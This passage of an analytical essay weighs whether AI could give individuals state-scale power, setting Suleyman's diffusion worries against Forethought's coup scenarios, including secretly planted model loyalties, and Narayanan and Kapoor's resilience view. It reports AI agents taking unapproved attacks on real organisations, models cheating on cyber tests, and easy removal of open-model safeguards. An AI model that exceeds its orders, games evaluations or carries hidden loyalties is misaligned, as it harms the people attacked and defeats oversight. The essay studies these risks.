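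Organisations can also buy the same AI. According to Stellar Moments' summary of his *Financial Times* interview, Suleyman expects "organizational AGI", teams of AI systems that together can run large institutions, within two or three years of February 2026. The UTS commentary on the same interview objected that the professional tasks he had in mind were mostly routine computer work, such as filling in spreadsheets. Running an institution involves much more than that.

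If he is right, however, the individual's gain looks smaller. The argument compares a person who has AI with an organisation that doesn't. A large retailer with the same AI would still have its capital, brand and contracts, so the individual might be as far behind as before.

### Who controls the AI

The third premise is that individuals can afford and control the AI. For now, cost limits the largest projects. Few people could spend $165,000 on 11 days of AI work, although many small companies could, and prices may fall. In the Bun case, access was a stricter limit than cost. Sumner worked at Anthropic, which let him use a version of Claude Fable 5 that it had not yet released. An outside programmer with the same skill and money could not have bought it in May.

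Anyone who rents an AI from its developer depends on that developer for their capacity. The developer can raise the price, withdraw the model or forbid certain uses. Companies depend on suppliers too, and a shop that rents its building still has capacity, but the AI's renter might lose their whole workforce at once. This risk is much less serious if they can switch to a competitor's model. A tester can check by running the same business with a model from a second developer. If the business still works, the capacity belongs to the business's owner in a fairly strong sense.

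People could also avoid the dependence by running a model that its developer lets anyone download. Suleyman worried that releasing every new generation of the most advanced models this way would spread power too quickly, though he told 80,000 Hours that he saw no serious added danger in Llama 2, the open model of the time. He admitted that his position was "a total conflict of interest", because the AI company he ran would benefit if others could not give such models away.

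The admission doesn't make him wrong about the danger, but his argument has to account for a drawback of restricting open models. A few companies would decide who gets organisation-scale capacity and on what terms. Suleyman had seen how hard it is to let outsiders check such decisions. In the same interview, he described an ethics board of nine independent members that he had helped set up at Google. It had no legal power to block a technology and saw only what the company chose to show it. The board took two years to prepare and collapsed within about a week of its announcement, in a dispute over one of its members.

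## When one person has the power of a state

Suleyman's sentence about individuals gaining the power of organisations ended with "or even states", which is a different kind of claim because states can compel people. The largest retailer in the world still needs customers who choose to buy and staff who choose to stay, while a state can tax people's income without their consent and imprison those who refuse to pay. In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory, a description that no firm fits.

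### What AI labour could supply

| What a state does | What AI labour could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coerces people lawfully | Surveillance, planning and control of armed machines | The weapons, and the legal authority to use them |
| Taxes | Working out what people owe and spotting evasion | A way to make people pay |
| Holds territory | Intelligence analysis, logistics and control of drones | Fuel, factories and physical presence |
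| Commands obedience | Propaganda, and officials that carry out every order | People's belief that the orders are legitimate |

AI labour could do much of a government's office work, but an AI tax office could not force people to pay without courts or police behind it. Someone who wanted the things in the last column would have to build them while an existing state resisted, or take over a state that already has them.

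Suleyman's phrase can therefore describe two dangers. One is diffusion, in which many individuals gain abilities that only states used to have, such as the ability to shut down a country's hospitals. The other is concentration, in which a few people use AI labour to take control of a state. Diffusion could do enormous damage without giving anyone state-scale power, the ability to do what normally only a state can do, such as coerce, defend, tax or govern a population.

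A person who gains a power that only states used to have doesn't become as powerful as a state, either. According to a 2023 essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, technology already lets individuals do things that only large nation-states could do 40 to 50 years ago. Anyone can now buy satellite photographs, for example. But states' satellites have also improved since then, and states still control the police.

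### The case for worrying about diffusion

Suleyman made his main argument in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. Citizens accept the state's monopoly on force in return for security and order. AI and synthetic biology could let small groups cause harm on a scale that only states could before. If governments can no longer protect people from such groups, people have less reason to accept that monopoly.

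One of the book's examples is WannaCry, a computer worm that spread around the world in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. Its makers used a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and that had leaked only weeks earlier.

This argument is behind Suleyman's objection to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In the 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called their unrestricted release naive over a twenty-year horizon. In the near term, he worried about people with bad intentions using AI, and he expected AI acting dangerously by itself to become a problem about a decade later. His case for limits therefore doesn't depend on an AI escaping human control.

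The argument is strongest where deterrence fails. If a government attacks another country's power grid, that country can strike back at the attacker's cities and army. A lone attacker may have nothing to lose, or may never be identified. The number of people with access matters too. If a million people had a tool capable of mass harm and only one in 100,000 wanted to use it that way, there would still be ten attackers.

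Suleyman weakened his own case by expecting the safeguards on open models to hold fairly well. He told Wiblin that undoing a model's safety training was "pretty hard" and took real expertise. He also thought that if developers left dangerous biological knowledge out of a model, it would probably be hard to add later.

Later evidence is less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that anyone with a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In October 2026 AISI also reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effect did not necessarily survive further training. The protein result doesn't settle the question for language models. Still, if safeguards on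 open models are easier to remove than Suleyman thought, the case for limiting release is stronger than the one he made.

He also proposed testing his own argument by asking what risk a model adds to those already on the open web. When someone compared limiting open models to catching rain in your hands, he accepted this as "a very good rebuttal" but still thought people needed to discuss the issue.

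### The case for worrying about concentration

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines the opposite danger. Until now, anyone who seized a state has needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers and officials have had to carry out orders, and enough of the public has had to go along. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

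Davidson and colleagues argue that AI workers could remove this safeguard. They describe three ways it might happen:

1. A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that one person.
2. Someone at an AI company secretly builds a loyalty into its models, and the army or the government later adopts them without finding it.
3. A few people get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

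A simple model shows why needing fewer people matters so much. Suppose a plot needs the cooperation of n people and each has a chance q of refusing, independently of the others. If a single refusal is enough to stop it, then:

- chance that the plot goes ahead = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops the plot, a plot that needs 100 people goes ahead 0.6% of the time. A plot that needs ten goes ahead 60% of the time, and one that needs three, 86%. The 5% is invented, and real coups can survive some refusals. Soldiers' decisions also aren't independent, because they watch what other soldiers do. But it's clear that a plot is more likely to go ahead when it needs fewer people.

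If 100 copies of one AI model replaced the 100 people, the plot would no longer depend on 100 separate decisions to take part, because copies with the same training will tend to make the same choice. One company's training decisions would therefore replace thousands of separate human judgements.

The argument is most convincing for a leader who already holds office. A president who wants to stay after losing an election already commands the army and controls the treasury, so the only thing missing from the last column of the table is other people's willingness to cooperate. A programmer with a brilliant AI but no army would need much more.

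However, the argument depends on AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials, and current agents are a long way from that. The agent running the café in Stockholm bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Davidson and colleagues are writing about future systems, so today's mistakes don't refute their argument, but these mistakes suggest that nobody could replace a ministry's staff with AI this year.

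Plotters would also need AI that stays within its orders, and current models don't always do this. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unapproved attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. A plotter could hardly trust such a model with an army, but the same unreliability makes it dangerous for everyone else to use.

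### Capability is not power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against both worries in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing without limit, but they think society can stop capability from turning into power. People worried about superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable AI will gain power, so they concentrate on making sure it has the right goals.

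They expect organisations to do much of this out of self-interest. Before a company lets an AI make important decisions, the AI has to work reliably on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, the company would stop using it long before putting it in charge of a factory. Companies can also limit each system to the access it needs, monitor what it does, and build in switches that stop it automatically.

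They argue that the best defences against misuse lie outside the model. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is helping a marketing team or a swindler, because both would make the same request. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest people. Spam filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop fraudulent emails whether a person or an AI wrote them.

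Defenders can use the same AI. A software company can have it search the company's own code for weaknesses and fix them before an attacker finds them, with the advantage of full access to the system. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have outperformed humans at finding software flaws for years. These tools have also been free to download, and defenders have made them a standard part of security work.

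WannaCry supports both this reply and Suleyman's view. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the worm spread, and it mostly hit computers that nobody had updated. Equal tools give defenders equal strength only if they use them. Large technology companies usually do, but Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among those at real risk.

Much of their confidence about jobs rests on how slowly organisations adopt new technology, but their later essay also concedes that an attacker doesn't have to redesign a workplace or satisfy a regulator before causing harm. Slow adoption therefore gives little protection against diffusion. It may even help attackers if, for example, a hospital takes three years to buy defences against them.

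Slow adoption gives more protection against a coup, because plotters can't replace soldiers with machines that the army hasn't bought. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but the coup argument depends heavily on military AI, and an army under pressure from a rival might adopt AI much faster than a hospital does.

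The argument that defenders get the same tools is also weaker when the threat is a coup. The defenders are then courts, parliaments, journalists and officials who refuse orders. If the plotters control the best models, these defenders may have no access to them, or only to versions with a hidden loyalty to the plotters. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power and authoritarianism among the harms they take most seriously, which is why they want powerful AI to be widely available. They are closer to Davidson and colleagues than to Suleyman on this point.

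Other critics reject their whole picture of gradual change. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe by controlling it, without making its goals match their own. If AI spreads quickly through government, institutions will have much less time to write rules for it, and the danger of a coup will grow. The cyber threat depends less on who is right, since both sides can agree that attackers move fast.

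Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI that beat professional fundraisers does not refute this, because participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus, which is much less than a usurper would need people to give up.

### What the cyber tests show

Of the state-like abilities, hacking has the best test evidence. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where taking full control requires 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. The AI starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

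In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. By May, AISI had tested a newer version, which finished twice as often and completed 3 of 10 attempts at a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model finished once, and Moonshot later released its weights.

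| Model | Weights | Reported | Full takeovers in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | April 2026 | 0 (16 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | April 2026 | 3 (22 steps on average) |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | May 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | closed | May 2026 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | open | July 2026 | 1 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, and two equally good models would fairly often differ by three or more successes. The newer Mythos Preview's success on the second network is better evidence that it had improved.

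Even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker who can try again cheaply. AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. If a model has a 10% chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

That calculation holds only if nobody notices the first nine attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, few of the usual security tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but did not conclude that it could break into well-defended ones. The network results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what the best models can now do. On the other hand, AISI has found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations,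 so anyone using such results should check how the models succeeded.

Even ten takeovers out of ten would fall far short of a state's abilities. An intelligence agency has to choose targets, get in, stay hidden for months, make sense of what it steals and fit the operation into a larger plan. Taking over one unguarded office network is a small part of that, but it may be enough to harm an organisation with few defences, such as a small hospital.

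### How far open models lag behind

AISI has also estimated how long such abilities take to reach models that anyone can download, by matching open-weight models with the earlier closed models closest to them in performance. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

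The estimate of four to seven months covers cyber tasks only, and AISI warns against applying it to other abilities. The figure from the simulated networks is the less reliable of the two because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. When AISI made the comparison, no open model had yet matched the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

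Kimi K3 has since matched part of it. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Moonshot planned to release K3's weights by 27 July, less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April. But K3's success rate was one in ten rather than three in ten, and it did much worse on another test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that leading American models produced full exploits, or working attacks, in 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 and GLM-5.2 produced none. An open model's lag can therefore be much longer on one cyber test than on another.

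Closed models can spread similar abilities even faster. Anthropic had not made Mythos Preview generally available, but by 30 April, 23 days after its announcement, Willison pointed out that GPT-5.5 was open to the public. AISI had found the two models comparable. OpenAI can still monitor GPT-5.5's users, ban them or withdraw the model, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

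Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself, according to The Decoder. Narayanan and Kapoor have this kind of use in mind. A ban on open models would have taken a useful tool away from Hugging Face, though this case doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers overall.

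### What the biology trial shows

Suleyman mentioned biology most often when he talked about giving dangerous abilities to individuals. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 novices. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 for a set of laboratory tasks, and the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole set, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

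This is good evidence that those models didn't turn large numbers of novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they didn't help at all. The percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the standard used in the persuasion trials, a tester would need about 320 people per group. The trial had fewer than 160 people in both groups combined.

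The result fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that information is only one obstacle to a biological attack, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Whether or not AI is involved, society can strengthen defences at each of these points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The trial did not test models released since, or trained scientists, who already have the practical skill and may need help with something else. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Cyber results changed so quickly between April and July that a finding from mid-2025 is a poor basis for confidence about current AI. Repeating the trial with several hundred people and a current model would be expensive but very informative.

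### What would count as evidence of state-scale power

None of these tests measures power over people who resist, so a test of diffusion would need an active opponent. One team could use an AI to attack a realistic copy of a hospital network while professional defenders used the same AI to protect it. The score should include both whether the attack worked and how long the hospital was out of action. A week of chaos would do terrible harm, but the state would survive it. It would be much more alarming if a small group could keep causing such damage for months while a government with the same tools tried to stop it.

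The most useful measure of how concentrated power is would be the number of people whose refusal could stop an act of force. Arresting a politician today, for example, may need the consent of a prosecutor, a judge, a police commander and several officers. If AI systems took over some of these jobs and the number fell from twelve people to two, power would have become more concentrated, even if every official was honest and no coup had taken place. Governments could track this number before they put AI into a police force or an army.

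Testers can also give military and police AI systems plainly unlawful orders in simulation and record how often they obey. Secret loyalties are harder to test for, because a well-hidden one would affect a model's behavior only in certain circumstances. One team can plant a loyalty in a model and have a second team try to find it without being told what it is. AISI ran a similar game in 2025 to test ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. If skilled auditors regularly missed planted loyalties, nobody could safely rely on an audit that found nothing.

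Making $1 million would provide no evidence of this kind. Unlike a shop's customers, people subject to state power can't walk away. The profit also depends on a state, whose courts enforce the shop's contracts and whose police protect its stock from theft. A well-designed business test disqualifies any system that breaks the law, so an AI that coerced people would fail. The test can show that an AI is good at getting things done with other people's consent, but it can't show what the AI could do without that consent.

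A larger profit wouldn't be enough to give someone the power of a state. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars still pay fines and obey court orders, though they can lobby for laws that suit them better. Money brings that power only if its owner can buy the obedience of soldiers and officials, or no longer needs their obedience.

### Policies that pull in different directions

Suleyman's proposals are meant to slow the spread of dangerous abilities and give governments time to respond. *The Coming Wave* calls for audits of what AI models can do, the use of scarce computer chips as a choke point, and international treaties. In the interview, he also said the law should require AI companies to disclose the size of their latest models and to keep their models from coaching people in making weapons. He wanted to ban AI in election campaigns as well.

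Davidson and colleagues are more concerned with the people who control the models. They want AI developers and governments to adopt rules against using AI to seize power, train models to follow those rules, and let independent experts check the models for secret loyalties. They also want several institutions to have access to the most advanced abilities, so that no leader or company can use them alone.

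Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first, by which they mean preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands because many organisations already know how to build it, and a defence that depends on secrecy fails completely once someone leaks a model. Their later essay adds that limits on release reduce liberty by punishing companies and honest users for what criminals might do. In the 1990s the US government restricted encryption software, a technology that now protects online banking, on similar grounds and later had to drop the restrictions.

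| Policy | Effect on diffusion | Effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Audit models before release | Gives warning of dangerous abilities | Helps if the auditors also look for hidden loyalties |
| Limit open-weight release | Delays access, by months on present evidence | Leaves the best models with a few companies and governments |
| Strengthen hospitals, power grids and DNA screening | Makes attacks less damaging | Does little to restrain someone who commands the army |
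| Require military AI to refuse unlawful orders | Does little | Puts back some of the resistance that human soldiers provide |
| Give several institutions access to the best models | Creates more places from which they could leak | Makes it harder for one group to gain a decisive lead |

The two aims conflict most clearly over limits on open models. Keeping the weights secret helps for a while if the main danger is a lone attacker, but if the danger is a coup, secrecy may leave courts and journalists weaker than the people they have to restrain. Suleyman told Wiblin that centralised power was an equally bad threat, so he would need to pair any limit on release with strong checks on the companies that hold the models.

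A delay of a few months only postpones an attack unless defenders use the time to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release, done well, could give defenders a head start. An AI company could let hospitals and power companies use a new model to find their own weaknesses before the public gets access. If they fix those weaknesses within four months, the delay has helped even if an equally good open model then appears.

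Companies and governments can put checks on the people in charge before there is agreement about open models. An AI company can require several people to approve any change to a model's loyalties, keep records of such changes that its chief executive can't erase, and protect employees who report abuse. Governments can write similar rules for their own AI, but a head of state planning a coup would have a strong reason to weaken them. Parliaments and courts therefore need their own technical staff and the legal right to inspect the systems.
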